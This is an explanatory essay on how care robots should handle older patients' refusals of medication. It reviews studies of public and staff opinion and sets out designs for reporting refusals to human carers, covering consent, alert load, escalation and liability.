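The four experiments recruited about 2,100 people. Each participant read one version and rated Lena's conduct from 1 to 7 on ten statements, such as that it was morally right or that it was inhumane. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings associated with one factor after excluding the variation explained by the others. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

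| People analysed | What the experiment added | Effect of respecting the refusal or using force | Effect of that choice on the gap between human and robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 981 people online | Lena is good or bad at her job | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 267 library visitors | The patient is alive or dead the next day | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 500 people online | The chief physician is a human or an AI | 0.17 | 0.06 |

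On average, people preferred Lena to leave the patient alone, whether she was a human or a robot. When she used force, they rated the robot lower than the human (by 0.56 to 0.97 points in the first three experiments), but they rated the two about equally when she respected the refusal.

The later experiments tested possible explanations for the harsher view of robots. People rated the robot lower for using force even when it was praised for its work in the story, which suggests that doubts about robots' nursing skills don't explain the difference. The difference remained whether the patient was well the next day or had died of a sudden illness, although a death lowered the ratings for every choice. It also remained when the physician was an AI. People approved most when a robot nurse disobeyed an AI physician to respect the patient's refusal.

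People generally preferred to respect the patient, with one odd exception. If the human nurse was bad at her job, they preferred her to obey the physician, even though that meant using force. They may have doubted her judgment that the medicine was unnecessary.

*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* calls the harsher standard for robots the "asymmetry effect" and describes a similar result for sea rescues. People disapprove when a robot saves the two drunk people who caused an accident rather than the one innocent victim, but they accept either choice from a human lifeguard. So people seem to object to only some of the moral decisions machines make.

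The experiments are good evidence that people don't want a robot to use force. They are weaker evidence about reminders and reports, because the story has only two endings. Lena can't ask the patient what is wrong, ring the physician or come back after lunch. To respect the refusal she also has to disobey an order, so people may have been approving of her independence as well as her respect for the patient. And since the patient can do without the medicine, the ratings don't show what people would think if it were vital, as insulin can be.

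### Warm or competent

A robot can decline to accept a patient's refusal without touching the patient. *Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) adapted Lena's story to test this with 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal. In this version, Lena looks after Mrs M., who has a physical illness but no cognitive problems and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant.

Lena, again either a nurse or a robot, first says either that taking the medicine benefits Mrs M.'s immunity and stamina (gain framing) or that not taking it harms them (loss framing). She then says either "I respect your decision not to take the medication" or "I do not accept your decision, you will have to take the medication". Each participant read one of the eight resulting versions.

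| Average rating of Lena, from 1 to 7 | She accepts the refusal | She doesn't accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Accepting the refusal made Lena seem much warmer, by about 1.5 points. Insisting made her seem slightly more competent and trustworthy, by about 0.3 points on each.

This split matters to designers because which robot seems better depends on the question they ask. A company that asks people which of two prototypes they trust more could choose the one that tells a capable woman she has no choice. If it asked which had behaved more acceptably, it would probably choose the other. The buyer and the user may also want different things. A son who worries about his mother's tablets might pay for a competent robot that his mother, who has to live with it, finds cold.

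The designer may not have to choose between warmth and competence, because the experiment gave Lena only two possible replies. People might have found her both warm and competent if she had said, "That's up to you. Shall I ask whether it comes in a form that tastes better?" The experiment didn't test such a reply, but Soares and colleagues recommend something close to it, which is to find out what the patient is trying to communicate by refusing.

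The framing affected only ratings of trustworthiness. When Lena talked about the benefits of the medicine, she scored 5.54 for trustworthiness if she then insisted and 5.01 if she accepted the refusal. When she talked about the harm of not taking it, insisting made no difference. A designer could therefore make an overbearing robot look more trustworthy by having it mention benefits, without making it treat anyone better. The result doesn't show which framing would persuade Mrs M., because the participants were onlookers.

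Unlike in the Finnish experiments, people found the robot's behaviour as acceptable as the nurse's, even when it insisted. Perhaps they hold robots to a higher standard only when force is involved. The nurse may also have seemed more like a robot, because the story said in both versions that Lena followed instructions programmed through an AI system. People did hold the nurse more responsible for the decision than the robot (4.44 against 3.30).

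### Between giving up and insisting

Robohub's *Survey* (2016) covered a wider range of responses. In its scenario, Annie, an elderly woman who lives at home, refuses her medicine, and readers had to judge how far her robot may intrude on her privacy and autonomy to protect her health. The two researchers who ran it later put the question to American online workers and analysed 223 sets of answers.

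Participants considered six actions that affect Annie's autonomy, from accepting her decision up to restraining her and giving her the medicine by force. Another six affect her privacy, from telling nobody up to texting everyone who has asked to hear about problems. Participants said whether each action was permissible if going without the medicine would give Annie a particular condition. The eight conditions ranged from slightly poor eyesight to acute schizophrenia.

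More than three quarters of participants agreed with each other on about half the combinations of action and condition. The researchers derived five rules from these areas of agreement:

1. Always repeat the request.
2. Never restrain Annie.
3. Don't just do nothing if she would develop acute schizophrenia.
4. If she would develop severe Parkinson's disease, severe depression or acute schizophrenia, record the refusal and tell her doctor, someone she trusts, or both.
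5. Don't restrict her movements or take away her entertainment over the less severe conditions.

The fourth rule suggests that people find a report more acceptable when more is at stake. The statistical model shows the same trend. From the mildest condition to the most severe, the average share of people who permitted an action rose from about 45% to 67% for the privacy list and from about 32% to 43% for the autonomy list.

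The autonomy list includes tying up an old woman, and nothing on the privacy list is nearly as shocking. The percentages might have been reversed if the actions on the autonomy list had been milder, so they don't show that people care less about privacy than autonomy.

Schizophrenia is a serious illness that can also affect someone's capacity to make decisions, so participants who wanted the robot to act may have been worried about the harm or doubted that Annie could decide for herself. Their answers don't show which. The descriptions of the conditions also left out how soon each would start, so the survey can't show how long people think a robot should wait.

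The first rule is hard to apply because it doesn't specify how often the robot should repeat its request. In *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) surveyed 22 care workers and 25 nurses and other medical staff in Korea on this question, using the case of Mr K., whose lunchtime medicine makes him extremely sleepy. One day he doesn't want to take it, and the robot keeps hovering around him and telling him to.

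Both groups opposed stopping at the first refusal, averaging 3.1 and 3.2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Both mildly favoured stopping after about three requests (4.8). But the care workers equally favoured requiring Mr K. to take the medicine until he had finished the prescribed dose, which is hard to reconcile with stopping after three requests.

Care workers probably disagreed sharply about stopping after three requests, though the averages don't show it. Kim and colleagues report a standard deviation of 6.24 for these answers, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. The number fits the paper's other statistics if it is the variance, which would make the standard deviation about 2.5. That is close to the maximum for this scale, so many care workers must have chosen answers near the two ends.

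The team programmed its own robot, a teddy bear on wheels called Dori, to stop after three prompts and send a record to the person's family and medical staff. They didn't ask any older people about this rule, and they assumed an older person would share the family's goals. That assumption is risky for someone like Mr K., whose family may want him to take every tablet when he wants to stay awake in the afternoon. Three prompts won't reduce his sleepiness, but asking the prescriber about a different drug or a bedtime dose might.

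### Whose robot is it?

Some people think what the robot should do depends on who owns it. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll with 325 responses by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank. In one case, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself, tells her care robot to bring her a drink, although her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. In another, Jack, who is 42, severely obese and recovering from a stroke, tells his robot to bring him junk food.

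More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. Almost half of those who said a patient's own robot should always obey switched to "never" when it belonged to someone else. Yet respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter.

This inconsistency may arise because people treat ownership as a clue to what everyone agreed to. If Emma bought the robot to fetch things, she can reasonably expect it to fetch her a drink. If a hospital lent it to her to help her recover, she may have accepted some limits. If this explanation is right, a designer should ask what was agreed instead of relying on who owns the robot.

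The results also don't apply straightforwardly to refused medicine. Emma wants the robot to do something for her, and the owner of a machine normally has some say in how other people use it. A woman who refuses a tablet only wants the robot to leave her alone. Ownership might justify a robot in not pouring a drink, but it can't justify pressing someone to swallow a tablet, just as owning a bed doesn't entitle a hospital to medicate a capable patient lying in it.

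Some respondents suggested compromises in their comments. One proposed that the robot should decline once or twice and then obey. Another thought that the patient and the doctor should "go through the programming together", which would settle most of how the robot should respond to a refusal before it arrived.

### Views from a nursing home

People who live and work in care homes have more at stake than visitors to a website. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) is based on interviews and focus groups in a Swiss nursing home with five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The participants discussed a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. The refusals in this study are therefore of therapy, which is rarely as urgent as a dose of levodopa.

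All the groups agreed that if a resident refused, the decision should stand, even though therapy would be good for the resident. In one relative's words, the robot "should motivate but not decide". The caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders wanted the robot to encourage residents before accepting a refusal, but the residents themselves did not ask for this. Five residents are too few to show that residents in general dislike encouragement, but this is a reason to ask them before setting a robot to provide it.

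Staff already do some of this encouraging. One therapist said they always try at least twice to motivate a resident, then judge whether "two more sentences" might help or there is no chance. The therapist wondered whether a robot could recognise such nuances. A robot with a fixed limit of three prompts can't, because it allows the same number for someone who is wavering as for someone who has made up her mind.

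Some groups also disagreed about how the robot should persuade people. A few caregivers, therapists and relatives would let it mention a resident's own progress in therapy, but one caregiver warned against misusing health information in this way. Two relatives thought the robot should have some authority, as long as it was polite.

Participants sometimes put safety before autonomy. Some residents wanted to walk back to their rooms alone after therapy, one of them because they didn't want to burden the robot. A caregiver objected that some residents can't judge the danger and that staff may be unable to find them afterwards, so "safety comes first". The ACCOMPANY focus groups made a similar exception to autonomy for bad falls.

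This may be less of an exception than it seems, because stopping a resident who can't understand the danger is only soft paternalism. To find out whether staff put safety above autonomy, researchers would have to ask about a resident who understands the risk and wants to go anyway. Zhong and Schmiedel themselves think the robot could negotiate with the resident but should then accept the decision and tell staff.

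### What opinions can settle

Most of these people were judging a few sentences about a stranger, and none were refusing their own medicine when they answered. People may approve of something in a story that they would not accept at home. Someone may choose "repeat the request" for Annie but unplug their own robot after a few mornings of repeated requests. In the experiments about Lena, each person also saw only one ending. Laakasuo and colleagues point out that people might express a different preference if they could compare the alternatives directly.

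Few respondents were in the position of the people they were judging. About 3,400 people took part in these studies, but only 35 were recruited as care home residents. In the Brazilian and Portuguese sample, 11.5% had ever needed care themselves, and half of the people who judged Annie's case were 34 or younger. The respondents' opinions still have some value, since many of them will one day be patients, relatives or carers, but it is easier to accept reminders for someone else than for yourself.

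Asking only patients wouldn't fully solve the problem either. The Finnish residents who expected to get used to anything were the ones who needed the most care. Force might upset them less than other people imagine, but more likely their preferences had adapted to having little control.

Even a perfect survey of patients would not settle how the robot should treat each of them, because people are entitled to different treatment from what the majority prefers. Suppose that in a home of 40 residents, 80% welcome a second reminder and the rest dislike it. If the robot reminded everyone twice, eight people would have to put up with the extra reminder several times a day, although staff could have asked them their preference in a few minutes. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) notes that older people differ in how much privacy they expect and how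 much they want to customise their devices, so there will usually be such a minority.

Surveys are more useful for choosing a robot's default behaviour, before anyone has asked the person who will use it. A reasonable default would be for the robot to ask once more, never use force, and report a refusal only when the danger is serious. Most people in these studies would probably accept this. The user should then be able to make the robot intervene more or less. For example, a woman who knows she gives up too easily might ask it to remind her five times, and she shouldn't be stopped just because most people would hate this.

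Some questions shouldn't be decided by public opinion. Even if 90% of the public thought a daughter should be told about every tablet her mother refused, the mother would still have a claim to confidentiality. A capable person's right to refuse a medicine also doesn't depend on whether other people approve of her decision.

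## How should a report to a human carer be designed?

Even if a robot reports only serious refusals, someone has to decide what counts as serious, who gets called, and what happens if nobody answers. Makers of automatic dispensers have already had to settle most of these questions, although their machines can't distinguish a refusal from any other missed dose.

*An In-home Advanced Robotic System to Manage Elderly Home-care Patients' Medications* (Rantanen, Parkkari and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of the Evondos dispenser in Espoo, Finland. At the set time the machine speaks and lights up, and the patient presses a button to get a sachet of tablets. If she doesn't collect it in time, the machine locks the dose away and the system alerts the home-care service, which can phone or visit.

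Twenty-seven people used the dispenser at home for an average of 27 days and collected 98.7% of 2,090 doses on time. They left 12 sachets in the machine, and the machine failed to deliver another 15. After each failed delivery, someone brought the dose by hand within one to two hours.

The pilot shows that an alert from a machine can reliably bring a human to the door. It provides little evidence about refusals, because nurses had chosen patients who were committed to taking their medicines. The maker also paid for the study, and an investigator on duty brought the doses. An ordinary service may not have someone available to do that at 7 a.m. on a Sunday. Still, dispensers like this are common. The company reports more than 500 customer organisations, according to ITEA, a European software programme.

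According to *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), the ElliQ companion can keep track of medicines and notify a carer if the user feels unwell, but its maker's code of ethics allows it to share data only with the user's explicit and specific permission. The dispenser services, by contrast, treat a missed dose as their concern unless someone arranges otherwise. Two of the paper's seven authors work for ElliQ's maker, so the paper is better evidence of the company's intentions than of how ElliQ behaves in people's homes.

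### What should trigger a report?

The simplest trigger for a report is any dose that someone hasn't taken by a set time. Kleiven, Ljunggren and Solbjør (2020), in *Health professionals’ experiences with the implementation of a digital medication dispenser*, interviewed 26 staff in five Norwegian municipalities that use this method. The home-care service gets a notice that doesn't include the reason for the missed dose, so a professional phones the user to find out. The call may also reveal that the user has fallen. But staff have to make the same call whether the user refused, forgot or was out.

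Another option is to count missed doses. In a South African tuberculosis trial described in *The effect of smart pillboxes on TB stigma among adults*, patients received a text, a phone call or a home visit depending on how many times they had left their pillbox shut. Counting suits a slow-acting drug like amlodipine but would be useless for levodopa.

Carers want a robot to be selective about when it involves them. For *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed 14 family carers and professionals about a robot that would notice when someone with dementia is disoriented. Ten wanted it to involve a carer in some situations, such as when there was danger or the robot was unsure. Six wanted the alert to be timely and direct, and one family carer preferred a phone call because it would sound more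 urgent.

They also didn't want the robot to add to their work. Seven said that a carer's tolerance for a system strongly affects whether people keep using it. A mental health practitioner thought it would be much better if the robot could get someone back to bed without disturbing the carer. The interviews suggest a useful test for when to report, which is whether a human could do something that the robot can't. They weren't about refused medicine, though, and a robot that handles a refusal alone might do so by wearing the person down.

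For a robot that can hold a conversation, four triggers would cover most cases:

1. The person refuses a dose, and missing it could harm her before anyone next reads the record.
2. She has refused a slower-acting drug as many times as her prescriber specified.
3. She refuses and something else is new, such as fever, confusion or distress.
4. She asks the robot to tell someone.

Silence calls for someone to check on her, and a refusal that a clinician has already accepted needs no new report unless something changes.

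### How long should the robot wait?

Existing systems often wait less than an hour before alerting someone. The dispenser in *Improved Medication Adherence of an Elderly Diabetic Patient at a Dwelling Home* waits 30 minutes and then phones a son, daughter or pharmacist. *Missed-dose alerts for caregivers*, a help page for the DoseAlert phone app, recommends waiting 15 to 30 minutes for insulin, blood thinners and anti-seizure drugs, and 30 to 60 minutes for heart and blood-pressure drugs.

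The waits this small app maker recommends before an alert are much shorter than the clinical deadlines for warfarin and anti-seizure tablets. An early alert makes some sense if the patient has probably forgotten, since a quick call from her daughter may be enough. A patient who has told a robot "no" hasn't forgotten, so the robot can use the time before the deadline to ask why and let her reconsider.

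The latest safe time for a report depends on how fast a human can respond, so a service should measure its response time. If help takes up to two hours, as in the Finnish pilot, a visit about a missed levodopa dose could be about an hour and a half too late. A service that slow would need to phone the patient at once or arrange help closer to her home.

### Who should receive it?

*Maybe we should talk about it anyway* compares how two municipalities answer the alarm buttons that people at home press for help. In one, the alarm goes to the home-care nurse on duty, who often knows the person. In the other, it goes to a private call centre, where the staff aren't health workers and usually don't know the caller. They most often respond by phoning the home-care nurse.

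Someone who knows the person can judge a refusal much better than a stranger can, though a call centre may be easier to staff at night. A nurse who knows that Mrs Hall always turns down her water tablet before a bus trip can deal with the report in a minute, while a stranger would have to treat it as a possible emergency.

A report to staff should go to a role, such as "the nurse on duty", because a named nurse will sometimes be away. A report to a relative should reach only the person the patient agreed to, because a woman who agrees to let the robot tell her daughter hasn't agreed to let it tell someone else who has her daughter's phone.

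Technical faults should go to a technician first. *Novel remote electronic medication supply model for opioid-dependent outpatients with polypharmacy* followed two dispenser users. Over 1,566 monitored days, their machines had 92 technical errors, and the patients forgot only four doses. Staff fixed 85 of the errors remotely. If every error had gone to a nurse as a possible missed dose, nearly all her alerts would have been about machine faults rather than forgotten doses.

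### What should it say?

DoseAlert sends a notification with the patient's name, the medicine, the scheduled time and a sensibly cautious statement that she "may have missed" the dose. The 30-minute dispenser plays a recorded message, "The medicine has not been taken", which would be false if the patient took the dose from another box in the kitchen.

A report of a refusal needs more detail, and it can still be short:

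"Mrs Hall refused her 8 a.m. anti-seizure tablet at 8:05. She said it makes her dizzy. I offered it again at 8:40 and she said no. She can take it until 2 p.m. She knows I am telling you. Please phone her by noon."

The nurse can tell from her reason for refusing that this is probably a question for the prescriber. He can tell from the second offer that another reminder is unlikely to help, and from the two times whether he can finish what he is doing first. The robot should report only what it heard and saw, and leave any judgement about her capacity to the nurse.

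The details shouldn't appear on a phone's lock screen, where anyone in the staff room can read them. The robot can also leave most of the conversation out of the report. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, who ran a small pilot, argue in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* that a carebot's language model should run offline inside the home. A report has to leave the home, but it can be six sentences long and omit the hour the patient spent talking about her son's divorce.

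The recipient also needs a way to reply. An Evondos app lets staff send text to the display on a client's dispenser, and the Homecare Association (2025) describes a British care provider whose medication robot has a two-way video link. Video is more useful in Mrs Hall's case, because the nurse can ask about her dizziness and see whether she looks ill. Mrs Hall should be able to decline the video and talk by phone instead.

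### What should the person be told?

The robot should tell the person who refused the medication whom it is about to contact and what it will say. For *Designing for Caregiving* (2022), Stegner and Mutlu watched carers at work in an American senior living community. The carers asked permission and explained what they were doing, even when the task was straightforward or the resident couldn't opt out of it. A robot can do the same in one sentence. The person can also then correct a mistake before it reaches anyone else, for example by saying "I was saying no to the tea."

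After a report is sent, the patient should be told what happened to it. DoseAlert notifies the patient when a carer acknowledges an alert, so she knows who has seen it and that a call may be coming.

ElliQ's makers designed it not to discuss medicines in front of a guest. This is polite, but waiting for the guest to leave could use up the time before a deadline. The robot could ask to speak in private, or show "May I speak to you?" on its screen.

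She may also say, "Don't tell the nurse." If she can withdraw her consent to reporting, the robot should not report. If she arranged earlier for it to report anyway, it should remind her of that. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, argue in general that a robot that disobeys someone should explain why and offer an alternative if it can. Here it might offer to let her speak to the nurse first.

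### What if nobody answers?

The simplest design sends one alert per missed dose, as DoseAlert does. This is less stressful for the carer, but there is no backup if she is away from her phone. The Evondos system has a chain of contacts, and its alarm stays on until someone has resolved the problem. *Gerontechnology* describes a support system for people with cognitive impairment and their relatives, with other routes for alerts if a relative is abroad or doesn't answer.

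A nurse can acknowledge a report while on the bus and then forget to act on it. The robot should therefore ask for two confirmations, one when the nurse has seen the report and another when the nurse has dealt with it.

Suppose a robot contacts three people in turn, waits ten minutes for each to answer, and each does so 80% of the time. If their chances of answering are independent, all three fail to answer only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But the robot contacts the third person 20 minutes after the first, so to meet the same deadline it has to start at least 20 minutes earlier than if it contacted only one person.

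The three contacts' chances of answering an alert are rarely independent, because all three may be in the same staff meeting or on the same broken network. At least one contact should be somewhere else and reachable by an ordinary phone call. One carer in *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors* warned that "you can't rely on the phone ping".

### What should the robot only record?

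A carer has to stop other work to deal with each report. In the community that Stegner and Mutlu studied, assisted living had at least one carer for every ten residents, slightly more staff than usual. Even so, carers often had to leave one resident halfway through a task to help another. A home therefore needs an alert budget, an estimate of how many alerts a robot will send and how many the staff can handle.

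In a hypothetical home with 40 residents and 160 doses a day, residents refuse 5% of doses, and the robot wrongly flags 3% of the doses they take as refusals. That makes eight refusals and about 4.6 false flags a day. If the robot reports all of them, staff get about 13 alerts a day, and 36% of them are false.

If the robot reports refusals of only the most critical fifth of doses, and residents refuse these as often as any others, staff get about 2.5 alerts a day, including roughly 0.9 false ones. The proportion of false alerts stays the same because reporting on fewer doses doesn't improve the robot's sensors.

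The assumed rates are guesses, so the last row uses rates from real wearable sensors for comparison. In a 2014 study summarised in *Artificial intelligence in the field of pharmacy practice*, the sensors recognised 84% of pill-taking and had a false alarm rate of 13%. The refusal rate in that row is still the assumed 5% of doses.

| Source of the rate | What would set off an alert | Alerts a day for 160 doses |
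|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | A refusal or a false flag | 13 |
| Rantanen and colleagues | A sachet left behind or not delivered | 2 |
| *Medication Dispensing Patterns Among Individuals With Serious Mental Illness* | A dose not dispensed within two hours | 11 |
| *Novel remote electronic medication supply model for opioid-dependent outpatients with polypharmacy* | A technical error or a forgotten dose | 10 |
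| *Artificial intelligence in the field of pharmacy practice* | No pill-taking detected | 31, of which 24 are false |

None of these sources measured how often people refuse. The first group of real users had volunteered and wanted their medicines. The second group collected 92.9% of 125,198 doses in time, but some of the other doses may have come from outside the machine. The range of 2 to 31 alerts a day suggests that a home should count its own alerts. It could run the robot for two weeks without sending alerts and compare the robot's log with what staff know before connecting the robot to anyone's phone.

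Daily averages also don't show when alerts arrive. In the mental illness study, users collected more than 80% of their medicines between 6 and 10 in the morning or evening. If refusals follow the same pattern, about ten of the 13 alerts will come while staff are getting people up or putting them to bed.

Alert fatigue means that people respond more slowly to alerts, or stop responding, because they get too many. Even the person taking the medicine may ignore a machine. *A Spanish Pillbox App for Elderly Patients Taking Multiple Medications* reports a trial of a reminder app in which patients didn't deal with 10.5% of the 31,383 reminders they received. We can't infer from this figure how nurses would behave.

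If the robot reports every refusal, alert fatigue can cause staff to fail to deal with more of the critical ones in time. As an invented example, suppose a home has 1.6 critical refusals a day, and staff deal with 95% of alerts in time when they get two or three a day, but only 80% when they get 13. With the short list, staff fail to deal with a critical refusal in time about every 12 days. If the robot reports everything, this happens about every three days.

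But the short list has a drawback too, because it leaves 6.4 refusals a day in the record. If one in a hundred of these calls for help the same day, perhaps because the resident has started to choke on tablets, staff will learn too late about one resident every 16 days. Someone should read the record every day. The assisted living carers usually wrote up their notes at the end of a shift, which would be a natural time to check it.

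The robot can also cut false alerts by asking the resident a question before reporting. If asking "Did you take the white tablet?" prevents two thirds of the false alerts, the total falls from about 13 alerts a day to between nine and ten, without hiding any refusals. Answering takes the resident a few seconds, while a false alert might take a nurse 15 minutes.

### Who may change the settings?

The carers who spoke to Stegner and Mutlu wanted to give a robot spoken commands and to program its rounds. All but one of those who discussed commands thought the robot should follow a hierarchy. One carer suggested a nurse manager should set its priorities, and carers should be able to interrupt it when, for example, six residents are calling and someone has just fallen.

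Asking carers and learning from their answers makes sense for a laundry round, because carers know a great deal that nobody writes down, such as which blanket goes on first. But Stegner and Mutlu also suggest that the robot should ask a carer when a resident's wishes conflict with the prescribed care, such as when a resident is hesitant to take medication. The robot would learn from the answers and ask less often. If a morning carer likes to press residents, the robot could learn to press them too. The study involved seven carers but no residents, who are the people the robot might press.

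A robot can safely learn that Mrs Hall prefers her tablets after breakfast. It shouldn't learn when to report her or how hard to push. Those settings need an owner:

| Setting | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Deadline, and number of refusals before a report | Prescriber or pharmacist, after discussing it with the person |
| Number and timing of reminders | The person |
| Which relatives receive reports | The person |
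| Which staff receive reports, and in what order | The care service, with the person's agreement |
| Marking a refusal as accepted | A clinician who has spoken to the person |
| Testing and repairs | The technician |

If the person lacks the capacity to make one of these decisions, whoever has the legal authority to make it for her does so. The robot should log every change, including who made it and when, and show her the log.

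ElliQ already divides authority in a similar way. A relative can suggest a goal, but ElliQ promotes it only if the user agrees. Health professionals can set medication instructions if the user has connected ElliQ to them. The company's team also discussed whether whoever paid for the robot should have a claim on the user's data, and decided to leave control with the user. So a son who bought the robot for his mother wouldn't be entitled to find out what she had refused.

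### How does someone give and withdraw consent?

Permission should be specific to a particular medicine and a particular recipient of the report. Mrs Hall should see a sample report before she agrees, because the sentence "we may share adherence data with your care team" wouldn't prepare most people for a phone call about this morning's tablet. Staff should ask for her permission again when a prescription changes.

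A person should be able to withdraw permission for reports just by saying, "Stop telling my daughter." The robot should say what will change and then make the change at once.

A patient also has to be able to stop using the robot without losing her medicine. In the Finnish pilot, one person gave up the dispenser after a day for lack of trust, and another after a week for fear of technology. A service can manage this if a nurse can start visiting again. If it has already cut the nurse's visits, the patient may keep the robot only because she has no other way to get her tablets.

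### A plan for a painkiller and a plan for insulin

Suppose a woman takes paracetamol four times a day for a sore hip. She has capacity, and she has asked the robot not to repeat an offer she has turned down.

| Time | What the robot does | Who hears |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 a.m. | Offers the tablets. She refuses, and it asks how her hip is and whether the tablets bother her. | Nobody |
| 9:05 a.m. | Records her answer and tells her she can ask for them later. | Nobody |
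| 1:00 p.m. | Offers the next dose as usual. | Nobody |
| 9:30 p.m. | Adds the day's refusals to the record as one line. | Whoever reads the daily record |
| Thursday | Shows her the week's record when the nurse visits. | The nurse, with her |
| After seven days without a dose | Asks whether she would like the prescriber to review the drug. | The prescriber, if she agrees |

The robot contacts the nurse sooner only if the patient asks it to, or if she falls or has severe new pain and has already agreed to it reporting these. If she asks for a late dose, the robot checks how long it is until the next one is due.

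The second plan is for a man with type 1 diabetes who injects long-acting insulin at 8 a.m. He has capacity and has agreed to the plan. His diabetes team wants a clinician to speak to him within two hours of any refusal. These times are illustrative, and a real team would set its own.

| Time | What the robot does | Who hears |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 a.m. | Reminds him. He refuses, and it asks why, whether he has eaten or feels ill, and for a glucose reading. | Nobody |
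| 8:05 a.m. | Tells him it is contacting the nurse and sends the report. | Nurse on duty |
| 8:15 a.m. | Phones if the nurse hasn't confirmed. | Nurse on duty |
| 8:25 a.m. | Phones the next contact. | On-call nurse at another site |
| 8:35 a.m. | Phones the third contact. | Urgent medical service named in the plan |
| 9:30 a.m. | Asks him whether a clinician has spoken to him. If not, it repeats the calls. | All three contacts |
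| 10:00 a.m. | If still nobody has, follows the team's standing instruction for a failed contact. | Urgent medical service and the service manager |

As he agreed beforehand, the robot calls an ambulance immediately if he vomits, breathes fast, or becomes drowsy or confused, or if his glucose passes the emergency limits in the plan. His daughter isn't on the list because he didn't add her.

If he changes his mind at 9:15, the nurse should tell him how much to inject and when to take the next dose. If he has capacity and still refuses, the nurse marks that morning's refusal as accepted and the robot stops reporting it. The robot still reports a new refusal the next morning, because a second day without insulin is much more dangerous than the first.

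### When a report is wrong or never arrives

When a patient collects a tablet, the robot should record "collected", because the patient may throw it away instead of swallowing it. Rantanen and colleagues assumed that patients had taken their medicines because they had collected the sachets and left nothing in them, but nobody watched them swallow the tablets. If a patient's seizures or glucose readings get worse, the clinician should remember that the patient may not have swallowed the tablets recorded as collected. Otherwise, the clinician may raise the dose of a drug that the patient isn't taking.

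A robot that mishears a patient may report a refusal she didn't make. It should check with her what it heard, include her words in the report, and send a correction to the same people if she later says the report was wrong. If it can't understand her after two attempts, it should report that it couldn't understand her. This may be important if her speech was clear the day before.

Reports can also fail to arrive without anyone noticing. In a trial of a tuberculosis pillbox, *A randomised controlled trial to evaluate a medication monitoring system*, five users got no text when they missed doses, and 37 of 49 got at least one text although they had opened the box on time. The trial counts these groups separately, so they may overlap. A nurse told Kleiven and colleagues that an alarm can become "false security", because staff stop paying attention and one day the battery is flat.

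A robot can send the service a brief signal every few minutes to show that it is working. If the signal stops, the service's computer raises the alarm. Someone has to be responsible for the repairs. One care worker in *A qualitative study of what care workers do to provide patient safety* looked after more than a hundred alarms with regular faults, and also had to deactivate them when people moved or died. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile for *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*. The caregivers generally liked care robots but worried about dependability and the need for human oversight.

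A relative may misuse an accurate report. ElliQ's *The companion robot developed for aging loved ones* advertises an app that helps relatives "stay informed", which many families will want. But a son could shout at his mother every evening over a list of refusals, or use it to argue that she should leave a house he hopes to sell. The safest default is to send reports only to professionals. If the mother adds her son, she should be able to see what he has read and remove him without him in the room, and the nurse should occasionally ask her in private how the arrangement is going. If the nurse suspects abuse, she should follow the service's safeguarding procedure.

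### Who answers for a failed report?

If a refusal isn't dealt with in time, responsibility lies with the people and organisations involved, not the robot, and depends on which step failed. If the software lost the message, the manufacturer may be liable. The care service may be liable if it left a former nurse's number in the settings, or if its nurse read the report and did nothing. A prescriber may be liable for setting a three-day reporting limit for a drug that can be delayed by only six hours. Several of them can share the blame.

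The Evondos pilot took place under an old EU directive that put the dispenser in the lowest-risk class of medical devices, so the maker signed its own declaration of conformity. The Medical Device Regulation replaced that directive in 2021, and software that gives clinicians information for treatment decisions now usually falls into a higher class and needs an outside assessment. Manufacturers must also monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. A companion robot with no medical purpose falls under general product safety rules instead.

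The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, expressly including software, that reach the European market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The EU's AI Act adds duties, which don't apply yet, for AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Makers must design for human oversight, and services must assign that oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

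American regulators put remote medication management systems in the middle of three risk classes. Patients who sue over a failed report rely mainly on state product liability and negligence law.

Under any of these rules, investigators will need to know when the robot sent the report, who saw it and what they did. Stegner and Mutlu recommend a care log that people can read, mainly so that carers can check what the robot has done and learned. The log should also include decisions about the settings. For example, a manager who turns off half the alerts to reduce interruptions for staff may have a good reason, but should record it when making the change.
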